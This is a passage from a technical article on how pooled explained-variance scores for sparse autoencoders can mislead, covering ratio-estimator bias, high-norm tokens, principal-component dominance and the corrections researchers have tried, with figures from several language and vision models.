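This is the leading term, of order 1/n. When the expected squared error is a fixed multiple of the squared distance, the term is zero and P and M are equal.

If one token in 1,000 is high-norm throughout the text, the formula gives a bias of about 15/n for case A, or 0.015 for a sample of 1,000 tokens. The true bias is 0.064, more than four times as large. About 37% of such samples contain no high-norm token, and in those p is 0.2, eleven times the correct value of 0.018. In samples with two or more, p is too low, but not by nearly enough to compensate.

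The approximation fails because it expands 1/(1 + δ) as a series, which is valid only if D̄ is less than twice m_D. Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, calls this condition "not unreasonable in an actual sample survey". But David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, wrote that the usual assumption is unlikely to hold for every possible sample except in special situations, and they derived bounds for the resulting error. In case A, any sample of 1,000 with three or more high-norm tokens violates the condition, and about 8% of samples have that many.

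Hartley and Ross found a bound that needs no series. Since p × D̄ = Ē, the average of this product over samples is P × m_D. Subtracting (average of p) × m_D gives the covariance of p and D̄, so

bias of p = −Cov(p, D̄) / m_D

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of p over samples is its standard error. Therefore

|bias of p| / (standard error of p) ≤ (standard deviation of D̄) / m_D = CV(D) / √n

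The right-hand side is the coefficient of variation of the sample mean in the denominator. When it is below 0.1, the bias is at most a tenth of the standard error, which is negligible by the usual rule, which Mussa takes from William Cochran's textbook.

For samples of 1,000 tokens in case A, the bound is 0.91 and the actual ratio of bias to standard error is 0.72. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes (28.7 / 0.1)², or about 83,000, independent tokens. At that size the bias is about 0.00018 and the standard error about 0.0018, so the ratio in case A is almost as large as the bound allows. The bias is then harmless, but the score is still not very precise, because its standard error is a tenth of its value.

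The mean per-token ratio doesn't have this problem, because it is a sample mean and therefore an unbiased estimate of M. With 1,000 tokens in case A, its standard error is 0.0002. Tokens very close to the mean activation can still inflate it. If activations have a smooth density around the mean in d dimensions, the chance that D_t falls below a small value ε shrinks like ε^(d/2). The ratios then have a finite mean if d is above 2 and a finite variance if d is above 4. Language-model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so these tokens should rarely matter unless nearly all the variation lies in a few dimensions.

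### Correcting the bias

Hartley and Ross also showed how to remove the bias entirely. They started with the sample mean of the per-token ratios, r̄, and subtracted an unbiased estimate of its difference from P. In the notation of Al-Jararha and Al-Haj Ebrahem (2012), in *A Ratio Estimator Under General Sampling Design*, simplified for a very large population, the result is

r̄ + [n / (n − 1)] × (Ē − r̄ D̄) / m_D

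The researcher has to know m_D, the mean squared distance over the whole population. This is manageable for an SAE because squared distances depend only on the language model, so anyone can measure them once on a large corpus.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. With 1,000 tokens in case A, it is 0.2 if the sample contains no high-norm token, 0.018 if it contains one, and −0.164 if it contains two, even though an error ratio can't be negative. Al-Jararha and Al-Haj Ebrahem found a milder tradeoff between bias and noise when they estimated the US poverty rate from random samples of states. With two states per sample, the Hartley-Ross estimate was off by only 0.07% on average, compared with 1.84% for a nearly identical estimate without the factor n/(n − 1), but its mean squared error was twice as large. With 25 states, the two were almost equally accurate.

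Maurice Quenouille's method, now called the jackknife, doesn't require m_D. It uses the fact that the leading bias is proportional to 1/n, and so is twice as large in half the sample. Let p be the pooled ratio of the full sample, and p₁ and p₂ the pooled ratios of two random halves. Then

2p − (p₁ + p₂) / 2

has no bias of order 1/n, because the doubled bias in the halves cancels the bias in 2p. Worthley illustrates it with a rent survey. One half of the sample has an average of $82.42, the other $75.81, and the full sample $79.22, so the corrected figure is $79.33. The method also works with more groups, each left out in turn, up to the point where every observation is its own group.

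Statisticians disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. In *On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs*, Deming (1963) gave his own proof that Quenouille's methods are efficient. James Durbin found that for a normally distributed denominator and a linear relationship, the correction reduced the variance as well as the bias. But according to Worthley, Leslie Kish and two colleagues thought the reduction in bias was too small to justify the extra computation. The extra computation is trivial today, but the method still relies on the 1/n expansion. For a sample of 1,000 tokens from case A that contains exactly one high-norm token, the uncorrected score is already right. The half containing that token has a ratio of 0.0095 and the other half 0.2, which gives a corrected score of −0.068. Leaving out one token at a time gives −0.147.

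These corrections were designed for denominators that vary moderately. When a sample has only one or two high-norm tokens, the main problem is that it contains too little information about how often such tokens occur and how large their norms are, and a correction formula can't add that information.

### How many tokens a pooled score depends on

Kish proposed a simple measure of this in 1965. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analyzing gravitational-wave data, describes it as the loss of precision that comes from unequal weights. If observation t has weight w_t, the effective sample size is

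n_eff = (Σ w_t)² / Σ w_t²

n_eff is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one observation has all the weight. In a pooled score, the weights are proportional to the squared distances D, so n_eff also equals n / (1 + CV(D)²). In the 1,000-token example, n_eff is 10,999² divided by about 100,001,000, or 1.2, so the pooled score effectively averages over little more than one token.

*MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for molecular simulations, notes that when m large weights dominate the total, n_eff is close to m, however many small weights there are. It also says that n_eff approaches the number of small weights when those dominate the total, but this is true only if they also dominate the sum of squares. If the example had one high-norm token among a million ordinary ones, that token would have only 1% of the total weight, but n_eff would be about 10,100. So a high-norm token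 can remove most of a pooled score's precision even when it doesn't dominate the score.

The same calculation is possible for the two models whose norm ratios chanind-goodfire measured, if we assume 1,024-token sequences with one high-norm token each and a mean activation near zero.

| Model or example | Effective tokens per sequence | Independent tokens needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token example | 1.2 | 83,000 |
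| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.8 | 57,000 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 40 | 2,400 |

Gemma needs far fewer tokens because its norms are less unequal.

Effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision. *balance* (2023), a description of software for survey weighting, notes that Kish's formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. In a pooled score, the outcome is r_t and the weight is proportional to D_t, and the gap between the two scores comes entirely from their correlation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticize the formula more strongly for importance sampling, a simulation method that reweights random draws. They argue that its derivation relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. The value of 1.2 is a sound description of how concentrated the weights are, but it can't replace a standard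 error.

### Infinite variance and infinite mean

All of this assumes that the squared distances have a finite variance. If the share of tokens with D_t above x falls like 1/x^α, the variance is finite only when α is above 2, and the mean only when α is above 1.

With α between 1 and 2, the pooled ratio still converges to P, but slowly. The typical error of D̄ shrinks like n^(1/α − 1) instead of 1/√n, so for α = 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. The Hartley-Ross bound becomes useless because CV(D) is infinite. Every actual sample still has a finite coefficient of variation, so the estimated bound can look reassuring until a larger token turns up. For the same reason, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) treats the effective sample size as unreliable when its estimated tail index is above 1/2, which corresponds to α below 2.

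If the mean squared distance is infinite, the pooled score may not converge as the number of tokens grows. *The Asymptotic Distribution of Randomly Weighted Sums and Self-normalized Sums* (Kevei and Mason, 2012) studies ratios of this form, Σ X_i Y_i / Σ Y_i, and assumes that X and Y are independent. Here X_i corresponds to a token's error ratio and Y_i to its squared distance. When the mean of Y is finite, the ratio converges to the mean of X, and even the largest term's share of the total shrinks to zero. When α is between 0 and 1, the mean of Y is infinite and the ratio remains random however large the sample is. The paper gives a formula for the ratio's limiting distribution in this case.

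For example, suppose that an SAE reconstructs half of all tokens perfectly and does no better than the mean activation on the other half, regardless of norm, and that α = 1/2. The mean per-token ratio is 0.5. Kevei and Mason's formula then gives (2/π) arcsin √x as the probability that the pooled ratio is below x. Values near 0 and 1 are the most likely. About 41% of very large evaluations would give a pooled ratio below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. Two researchers who tested the same SAE on separate samples of a trillion tokens could reach opposite conclusions.

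In the limiting case, the tail falls more slowly than any power of t. The largest weight then eventually accounts for almost the entire sum, and the pooled ratio has the same distribution as the ratio of a single random token. Leo Breiman proved these results in 1965, and *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture* (Pavlenkov, 2026) states them in modern form.

### Why real activations are a milder case

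Activations in a trained model can't have infinite variance. Each block reads a normalized vector, and with fixed weights there is a limit to the size of the vector it can add to the residual stream. The embeddings are finite too, so every norm has a ceiling. This rules out the behavior that Kevei and Mason describe for very large samples, but a sample of practical size may be too small. The 1,000-token example has a ceiling of 10,000 and still needs 83,000 independent tokens.

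High-norm tokens don't occur at random. If each sequence has one attention sink at the start, evaluating whole sequences fixes the number of high-norm tokens in the sample, which removes most of the variation in D̄. If every sequence of 1,000 tokens has one high-norm token with a squared distance of 10,000, D̄ is the same for every sequence, and the covariance in the Hartley-Ross identity is zero. A single sequence then gives an unbiased pooled score. If the squared distance of the high-norm token varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the coefficient of variation of D̄ is 0.09 for one sequence, which meets Cochran's rule. With a standard deviation of 50%, about 21 sequences are needed to meet it.

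The calculation for independent tokens is therefore too pessimistic for evaluations that keep sequences together, and about right for those that shuffle tokens from a large pool and score a random subset. Standard errors should also treat the sequence or document as the unit. Delisle and Tan do this for a different statistic, the share of important features that recur when they retrain an SAE. To get confidence intervals, they resample 75 whole articles 1,000 times instead of resampling tokens.

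Stratified sampling extends this to models where the number of high-norm tokens per sequence varies. The researcher sorts tokens into ordinary and high-norm ones, samples each group separately, and combines the group means using the share q of high-norm tokens in the full text:

P ≈ [(1 − q) Ē_ordinary + q Ē_high] / [(1 − q) D̄_ordinary + q D̄_high]

The sample can then include several hundred high-norm tokens even if q is one in a million, and tokens vary far less within each group than between the groups. Position is enough to separate the groups in GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the researcher has to sort tokens by norm. This requires an extra pass through the language model to measure q, but not through the SAE.

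### Averaging over batches

Some evaluations average the pooled ratios of separate batches. Suppose that a researcher draws batches of b tokens at random. Each batch ratio has the bias of a sample of size b, and so does their average. Adding batches makes the average more stable but doesn't bring it closer to P. In case A, the expected results are:

| Tokens per batch | Expected average of the batch ratios |
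|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1998 |
| 100 | 0.1811 |
| 1,000 | 0.0825 |
| 10,000 | 0.0200 |
| 100,000 | 0.0183 |

The correct pooled ratio, P, is 0.0182, and the first row is the mean per-token ratio, M. Setting n = 1 in the Hartley-Ross formula for the bias of p gives the covariance identity for P and M. The gap between the two scores therefore equals the bias of a pooled ratio computed from one token at a time, which is why the average moves steadily from M toward P as batches get larger.

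Cochran warned of the same problem in his textbook, for surveys that draw small samples from many strata, such as districts. A *separate* ratio estimator computes a ratio within each stratum and then combines the ratios. A *combined* ratio estimator adds up the numerators and the denominators first and divides once. Mussa explains that when the separate estimator is biased in the same direction in each of L strata, the bias in the estimated total grows in proportion to L, but the total's standard error grows only with √L. The bias therefore grows relative to the standard error as the number of strata rises. Shalabh's formulas show that splitting a fixed total sample into k similar strata multiplies the leading bias of the separate estimator by k.

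Random batches are strata that are all alike, so a plain average of their ratios behaves like a separate ratio estimator. With 100 batches of 1,000 tokens in case A, the average is about 0.082 with a standard error of 0.009. A researcher would report a narrow confidence interval around a number more than four times too large. Pooling the same 100,000 tokens gives a bias of 0.00015 and a standard error of 0.0017.

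Shalabh notes that separate estimators can be more precise than combined ones when the true ratio varies a lot between strata, provided that each stratum has a large enough sample. When the ratios are similar, there is little to gain. In an example from the lecture notes *Bias and Mean Squared Error of Ratio Estimators*, three strata have ratios of 1.80, 1.78 and 1.75, and the separate method gives 153.57 while the combined method gives 153.52. An evaluation that mixes code, prose and other text could reasonably report a ratio for each. But an unweighted average of those ratios would measure a different quantity from the pooled score, even with unlimited data from every source.

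The bias is small when batches consist of whole sequences with one attention sink each, but shuffling removes this protection. Delisle and Tan's training batches have 4,096 randomly drawn activations. If one in 128 tokens is high-norm, such a batch contains 32 of them on average, and the bias for an SAE like the one in case A would be about 3% of the pooled ratio, which is probably tolerable.

The averaged score can still be used to check the pooled one. Worthley describes a method by M. N. Murthy and N. S. Nanjamma for estimating the pooled ratio's bias. The average of L batch ratios has L times the leading bias of the pooled ratio, so the difference between the two, divided by L − 1, estimates that bias. With ten batches of 10,000 tokens in case A, the estimate is about 0.0002 and the true value is 0.00015. With batches of 1,000, the estimate is several times too large because the 1/n approximation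 fails at that size, though this is a conservative error.

A simple fix is to keep running totals of the squared errors, the activations and their squared norms, and divide only after the last batch. The code doesn't need the mean activation in advance, since these totals are enough to compute both the mean and the total squared distance from it. High-precision arithmetic is advisable for the totals, because when a few terms are enormous, rounding can otherwise erase the contribution of ordinary tokens.

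## Can a near-perfect pooled score hide poor reconstruction of everything else?

In the 1,000-token example, the SAE in case C explained 94.5% of the variance by the pooled formula but missed 60% of the squared distance on almost every token. Real models can be more extreme. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, with at most 64 active features per token. They used Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) in passages of at most 128 tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

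### Splitting the error along PC1

Let v be the vector of length one that points along PC1, and let e_t = x_t − x̂_t be the error on token t. The error has a part along v and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up:

‖e_t‖² = (v · e_t)² + ‖e_t − (v · e_t) v‖²

The activation's distance from the mean, x_t − μ, splits the same way. Write w for PC1's share of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances along v divided by the sum of all the D_t. Adding up over tokens and dividing gives

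pooled error ratio = w × (PC1 error ratio) + (1 − w) × (content error ratio)

The PC1 error ratio compares errors and distances along v only, and the content error ratio compares them in all other directions. Delisle and Tan call the variance in those directions the content variance.

If s is the share of the total squared error that lies along PC1, it follows that

content error ratio / pooled error ratio = (1 − s) / (1 − w)

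This equation is exact. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, s was below 0.003, so the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/(1 − w), which they call the dominance factor. This factor depends on the language model, the layer and the text, but not on the SAE. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890, so the pooled error ratio of 0.00037 corresponds to a content error ratio of 0.33.

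An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would explain 99.89% of the variance in this model. Reconstructing the other 3,583 directions perfectly as well would add only 0.11 percentage points.

Delisle and Tan measured both ratios in nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of held-out text. Six of them cover the range:

| Model | PC1 share | Explained variance (pooled) | Content variance unexplained | Content-to-total ratio |
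|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the nine models, Qwen-2.5-7B has the best pooled score but the worst content score, while Gemma-2-9B has the worst pooled score and ranks in the middle on content. The pooled error ratios differ by a factor of 180 across models, but the content error ratios differ by only a factor of three, so most of the variation in the pooled score comes from w.

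Comparing SAEs within one layer of one model is safer. They share the same factor, so the two scores rank them the same way as long as each SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly. This fits Heimersheim's finding that two different averages gave nearly proportional scores within a layer. Comparing SAEs from different layers is not safe, because the factor varies. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share implies a factor of about 16 at layer 3 and 14 at layer 12, but only 1.1 at the last layer.

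Despite its content error ratio of 0.33, the SAE reconstructs content much better than principal component analysis (PCA), the usual baseline for sparse reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PCA left 47% of the content variance unexplained, even with the best 64 components picked for each token, while the SAE left 32% unexplained on the same tokens. The SAE's reconstruction of content is still much worse than the 99.96% score suggests.

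An SAE deserves some credit for rebuilding PC1, because the model's predictions depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. But PC1 seems to hold little of what interpretability researchers look for in activations. Simple classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion averaged 86.2% accuracy on the full activations, 86.3% with PC1 removed and 38.7% on PC1 alone. The name "content" is still a little loose, since PC1 alone accounted for 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token was in Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because PC1 marks the first position, where the model has almost no context.

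### Directions and tokens

The dominance factor is calculated by splitting the error by direction, while the comparison of pooled and per-token scores splits it by token. Every token has both a component along PC1 and some content, so the content error ratio may differ from the error ratio on ordinary tokens.

The two splits are related because a very long vector creates a dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this for activations without the mean subtracted. Let M be the squared norm of the first token, R the sum of the squared norms of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then some direction holds at least this share of the total squared norm:

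(M + αR) / (M + R)

The best direction captures at least M + αR, because the first token's own direction captures all of M and αR from the other tokens.

The bound also shows why context length matters. With the norm ratio of 54.84 that chanind-goodfire measured in Qwen2.5-3B, one high-norm token in a context of 128 tokens guarantees a share of at least 96%, even if α is zero. In a context of 1,024 tokens, the guarantee is only the 75% calculated earlier. Delisle and Tan saw a similar dilution when they scored a published SAE for Pythia-160M on contexts of different lengths:

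| Context length | PC1 share | Pooled error ratio | Content error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The SAE is the same in every row. Its pooled error ratio rises fivefold because high-norm tokens become rarer, while its content error ratio falls slightly. The very large factors in the nine-model comparison therefore come partly from using short passages.

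Several high-norm tokens in a context produce one dominant direction only if they point the same way, which Sun and colleagues found they usually do. The two splits then coincide if ordinary tokens vary little along PC1 and high-norm tokens contribute little to the content error.

Delisle and Tan measured the squared error outside PC1 (the content error) separately for high-norm and ordinary tokens in three models. Their figures imply that high-norm tokens in GPT-2 were 1.4% of all tokens and had 0.6% of the content error. In Pythia-1.4B, the shares were 2.9% and 1.2%. The content error ratio for these two models therefore effectively measures how well ordinary tokens are reconstructed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of the tokens had about 26% of the content error, because the average content error was 18 times as large on a high-norm token as on an ordinary one. On a smaller validation sample, the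 SAEs left 32.3% of Qwen's content variance unexplained over all tokens and 27.8% over ordinary tokens. Most of Qwen's content error is therefore still on ordinary tokens, but the all-token figure somewhat overstates how poorly the SAEs reconstruct them.

Simply leaving high-norm tokens out of the score can still make reconstruction look better than it is. In the same sample, the pooled error ratio on the ordinary tokens of Qwen-2.5-7B was only 0.0135, about a twentieth of the content error ratio on those tokens. The likely reason is that the denominator still uses distances from the mean of all tokens, including the high-norm ones. The published figures imply that high-norm tokens are about 15,000 units away from the rest along PC1. Because they make up 1.9% of all tokens, they shift the mean about 280 units in that direction. Ordinary tokens are only about 65 units from their own mean,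 so measuring from the overall mean makes their squared distances about 20 times as large.

The mean per-token error ratio has the same flaw, because it divides by the same distances. For this SAE it would be around 0.014, an explained variance of over 98%, even though every token counts equally. In the 1,000-token example, the per-token average measured error on ordinary tokens well because their distances from the mean were set to 1. When high-norm tokens are long enough to move the mean well away from the ordinary tokens, the researcher also has to measure distances from the mean of the ordinary tokens alone. The distortion is smaller in GPT-2, where the pooled error ratio on ordinary tokens was 0.094 and the content error ratio was 0.136.

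Dropping the first position shrinks the factor only in models whose high-norm tokens all occur there. In Llama-3.1-8B the factor falls from about 29 to 1.03, because PC1's share drops from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, which still implies a factor of about 300.

### SAEs that other researchers have published

The SAEs in these comparisons were small ones that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. They also tested several published collections on WikiText, mostly in 128-token contexts. The median ratio of content error to total error varied widely:

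| Published SAEs | Median content-to-total ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, high-norm tokens removed | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M, 2,049-token contexts | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |

(The filtered Qwen Scope figure is for early and middle layers.)

Much of the last row's difference from the others comes from how each group prepares its activations, so the row is less reassuring than it looks. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start and end markers, where most high-norm tokens in those models occur. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs first rescale every token's activation to the same norm. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 in the rescaled space and 10.9 in the original one. Both figures are correct, but an explained variance for these SAEs is hard to interpret without knowing which space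 it was computed in.

A median over layers can also hide a problem in the middle of the network. The Gemma Scope SAEs for early and late layers of Gemma-2-9B had ratios of 1.04 and 1.05, but the ratio at layer 21 was 1.56. One SAE at that layer had a pooled error ratio of 0.249 and a content error ratio of 0.386. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, the ratio was about 2.2 at layer 13 of the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.35 at layer 22.

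Qwen Scope's ratio of 98.8 has a different cause from Qwen-2.5-7B's 891. Qwen Scope's training data excluded extreme activations, so its SAEs reconstruct high-norm tokens badly, which is the opposite failure. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, the pooled error ratio over all tokens was above 1, worse than predicting the mean, and the content error ratio was 178 for one SAE and 243 for another. The dominance factor, 1/(1 − w), also overstates the ratio here because s is not small. About half of the first SAE's squared error was along PC1, so the ratio was 175 rather than the predicted 345.

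At layer 30, the pooled score hides poor reconstruction of most tokens, which is the more familiar problem. Over all tokens, one Qwen Scope SAE had an error ratio of 0.074, meaning it explained 92.6% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with norms above five times the median, the error ratio rose to 0.284. Papers could correctly report that this SAE explains either 93% or 72% of the variance, depending on whether they include those tokens.

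### Vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. Some of these models develop a few high-norm patches, often in plain background areas. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on DINOv2-base, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images. They found a pooled error ratio of 0.013 and a content error ratio of 0.343, which is 26 times as high. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for 96.2% of the variance.

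The test was also run without the high-norm patches, using a version of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of those patches. PC1's share dropped to 4%, and the pooled and content error ratios were 0.428 and 0.441. The SAE for the model with registers is 33 times worse than the other one by the pooled score, but about 1.3 times worse by the content score. The experiment used only 512 training images, so the absolute error levels may not be typical, but the change in the gap between the two scores follows from the change in w.

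More direct evidence about tokens comes from Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, who scored high-norm patches separately in twelve vision models. They trained SAEs with about 30 active features per patch on average and chose a norm cutoff for each model after looking at how its patch norms were distributed. In all twelve, the SAEs rebuilt the high-norm patches better than average:

| Model | Error ratio, all patches | Error ratio, high-norm patches |
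|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 |

This matches case C, where the few tokens with the most weight also have the lowest error. Ro and colleagues did not report a separate ratio for ordinary patches, but their cosine similarities allow a rough estimate. In DINOv2-B, the average cosine over all patches was 0.911. A patch with that cosine has a squared error of at least 17% of its squared norm, more than four times the pooled error ratio of 3.9%.

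High-norm patches also seem easy to reconstruct. In DINOv2-B, the SAE used about 7 features on each of them, compared with 29 on an average patch. If their vectors are nearly parallel, a few features can reproduce most of each one, which would explain the lower count.

A result from a smaller model seems to conflict with this. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE only on high-norm patches of DINOv2-small, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. But they defined high-norm patches as the top 2.37% by norm, the rate that earlier researchers had reported for DINOv2. A fixed percentage always selects some patches, whether or not a separate high-norm group exists, and earlier work had described high-norm patches as emerging in the larger DINOv2 models.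 The low cosine may therefore come from patches at the upper end of an ordinary distribution of norms. Their SAE also had a different training objective and far fewer training patches than an SAE trained on all patches.

### Removing PC1 before training

Correcting the score of an existing SAE requires no training. A researcher who has the activations and reconstructions can estimate v, subtract the part along v from both, and compute the pooled ratio on what remains.

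Delisle and Tan also changed the training. They calculated PC1 from the training activations, subtracted each activation's component along it, and trained the SAE on the remainder. At the end they added the original PC1 component and the mean back to the reconstruction:

x̂ = μ + (v · (x − μ)) v + (the SAE's reconstruction of the rest)

The language model still receives PC1, but the SAE no longer has to use features to represent it. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features of a standard SAE had a noticeable component along PC1, which left almost none for anything else. Ordinary tokens used one to three such features in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

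The content error fell in all nine models, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. Part of this drop could come from the extra number the method stores per token, so Delisle and Tan repeated the test in four models with 63 features plus PC1. This preserved 99.4% of the reduction in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in the other three. The splice cost, the rise in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace activations, fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% elsewhere.

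These improvements are modest for most models. Qwen's is larger, but two thirds of it came from high-norm tokens, where the average squared error outside PC1 dropped from 21,004 to 2,506. On ordinary tokens, that error dropped by 15%, from 1,167 to 989. In GPT-2, the drop on ordinary tokens was about 2%. After the repair, the SAEs for the nine models still left between 11% and 28% of the content variance unexplained, so PC1 is not the main cause of their content error. In DINOv2-base, the content error ratio only fell from 0.343 to 0.333.

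The repair also leaves the pooled score as uninformative as before. Adding PC1 back guarantees near-perfect reconstruction along the direction that holds almost all the variance, and the pooled explained variance for Qwen-2.5-7B rises to 99.98%. A researcher who removes PC1 for training still has to report the content error separately.

The larger benefit of removing PC1 is that SAEs trained from different random starts agree more on their most important features. Many different sets of features can add up to PC1 exactly, and they all score perfectly along it, so the score is no basis for choosing between them. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the model's predictions suffered without them, and on average only 3 of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. With PC1 removed, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the models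 where PC1 had caused this problem. A near-perfect pooled score is therefore weak evidence even about the part of the activation that the SAE does rebuild, because different features could produce the same score.

### Whitening

Whitening is an older way to stop one direction from dominating. It rotates activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so all directions have the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) reports tests of whitening on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For SAEs with a fixed number of active features, explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794, while the accuracy of classifiers that use a single SAE feature rose from 0.754 to 0.809. For an older SAE design that keeps features sparse with a penalty, explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.772 and accuracy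 rose by a similar amount.

Sarawatula and Klindt describe this as a small loss of reconstruction quality in exchange for more interpretable features. They suggest the loss may occur because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. That is possible, but a drop in explained variance doesn't show that the content was reconstructed less well, since the drop could come entirely from PC1.

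In Qwen-2.5-7B, the near-perfect pooled score did come from PC1. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on whitened activations, the pooled error ratio rose to 2.4 times its standard value, but the content error fell by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% reduction from removing PC1 with the same number of coefficients. About three quarters of the remaining squared error lay along PC1. A researcher choosing between the two SAEs by pooled explained variance would pick the standard one, which reconstructs content much less accurately.

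This test is weaker evidence about whitening in general than it seems. To keep the calculation stable, Delisle and Tan added a constant to every variance before dividing, equal to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B that constant is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so nearly all of them were divided by about the same number. The procedure mainly shrank PC1 and barely changed the relative sizes of most other directions, which would explain why it performed so much like removing PC1.

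Gemma-2-2B is a better test of true whitening because PC1 is less dominant there and the constant is smaller relative to the other directions. In that model, whitening slightly increased the content error ratio, from 0.198 to 0.200, while removing PC1 reduced it to 0.195. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening reduced the content error by less than 2%, about as much as removing PC1 did, but the models' prediction loss was higher with the whitened SAEs' reconstructions in place than with those of standard SAEs. Removing PC1 has the advantage of restoring the dominant direction exactly, whereas whitening reduces the training penalty for errors along that direction, and converting the reconstruction back to the original scale then magnifies them.

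## Can a good average hide a collapse on the high-norm tokens themselves?

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly and left out much of the content. Some SAEs have the opposite problem and fail badly on high-norm tokens while doing well on ordinary ones. A pooled score over all tokens normally reveals this, as it did in case B of the 1,000-token example. But researchers often remove high-norm tokens before training an SAE, scoring it, or both. If they remove these tokens before scoring, the failure can't affect the score.

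### Leaving the tokens out

Removing a token from an evaluation gives it a weight of zero. In the example, once the high-norm token is removed, the SAEs in cases A and B both have an error ratio of 0.2, whichever average the researcher uses.

Researchers have good reasons to remove these tokens. A start marker always comes first, so its activation at a given layer is the same vector every time. The features of that vector contain no information about a particular text, and anyone who needs the vector can store one copy. If a text begins with an ordinary word instead, the vectors differ, but Sun and colleagues found that normalization makes high-norm tokens nearly identical. Removal also makes training easier, because otherwise a few tokens account for most of the squared error.

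Several widely used tools and recent studies remove some of these tokens:

| Tool or study | Tokens left out | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Start, end and padding tokens | All metrics |
| Qwen Scope | Activations with extreme norms | Training |
| SAEBench | Start, end and padding tokens | Explained variance |
| chanind-goodfire, using SAELens | First position and special tokens | Training |
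| *Deep Latents, Long Memory* | Start markers, then tokens above a norm cutoff | Explained variance |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) computed its metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked the special tokens when combining the results. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports filtering out activations with extremely large norms to stabilize the training objective. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence. The SAELens row describes one study's settings, which may not be the library's defaults.

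These rules remove different tokens. A rule based on token type misses high-norm tokens that are ordinary words or numbers, and a rule based on position misses those that occur later in the text. A norm cutoff catches every high-norm token, but some of those tokens are real text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that some samples have a second high-norm token after the first, from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B onward. In the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, this second token is usually a digit.

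It also matters whether researchers remove high-norm tokens from training, scoring, or both. If they train an SAE without these tokens but include them in the score, a failure shows up clearly, as it did when Delisle and Tan scored Qwen Scope on all tokens. If they remove the tokens from both, the score can be excellent, but it doesn't measure how the SAE handles them.

### Training at low precision

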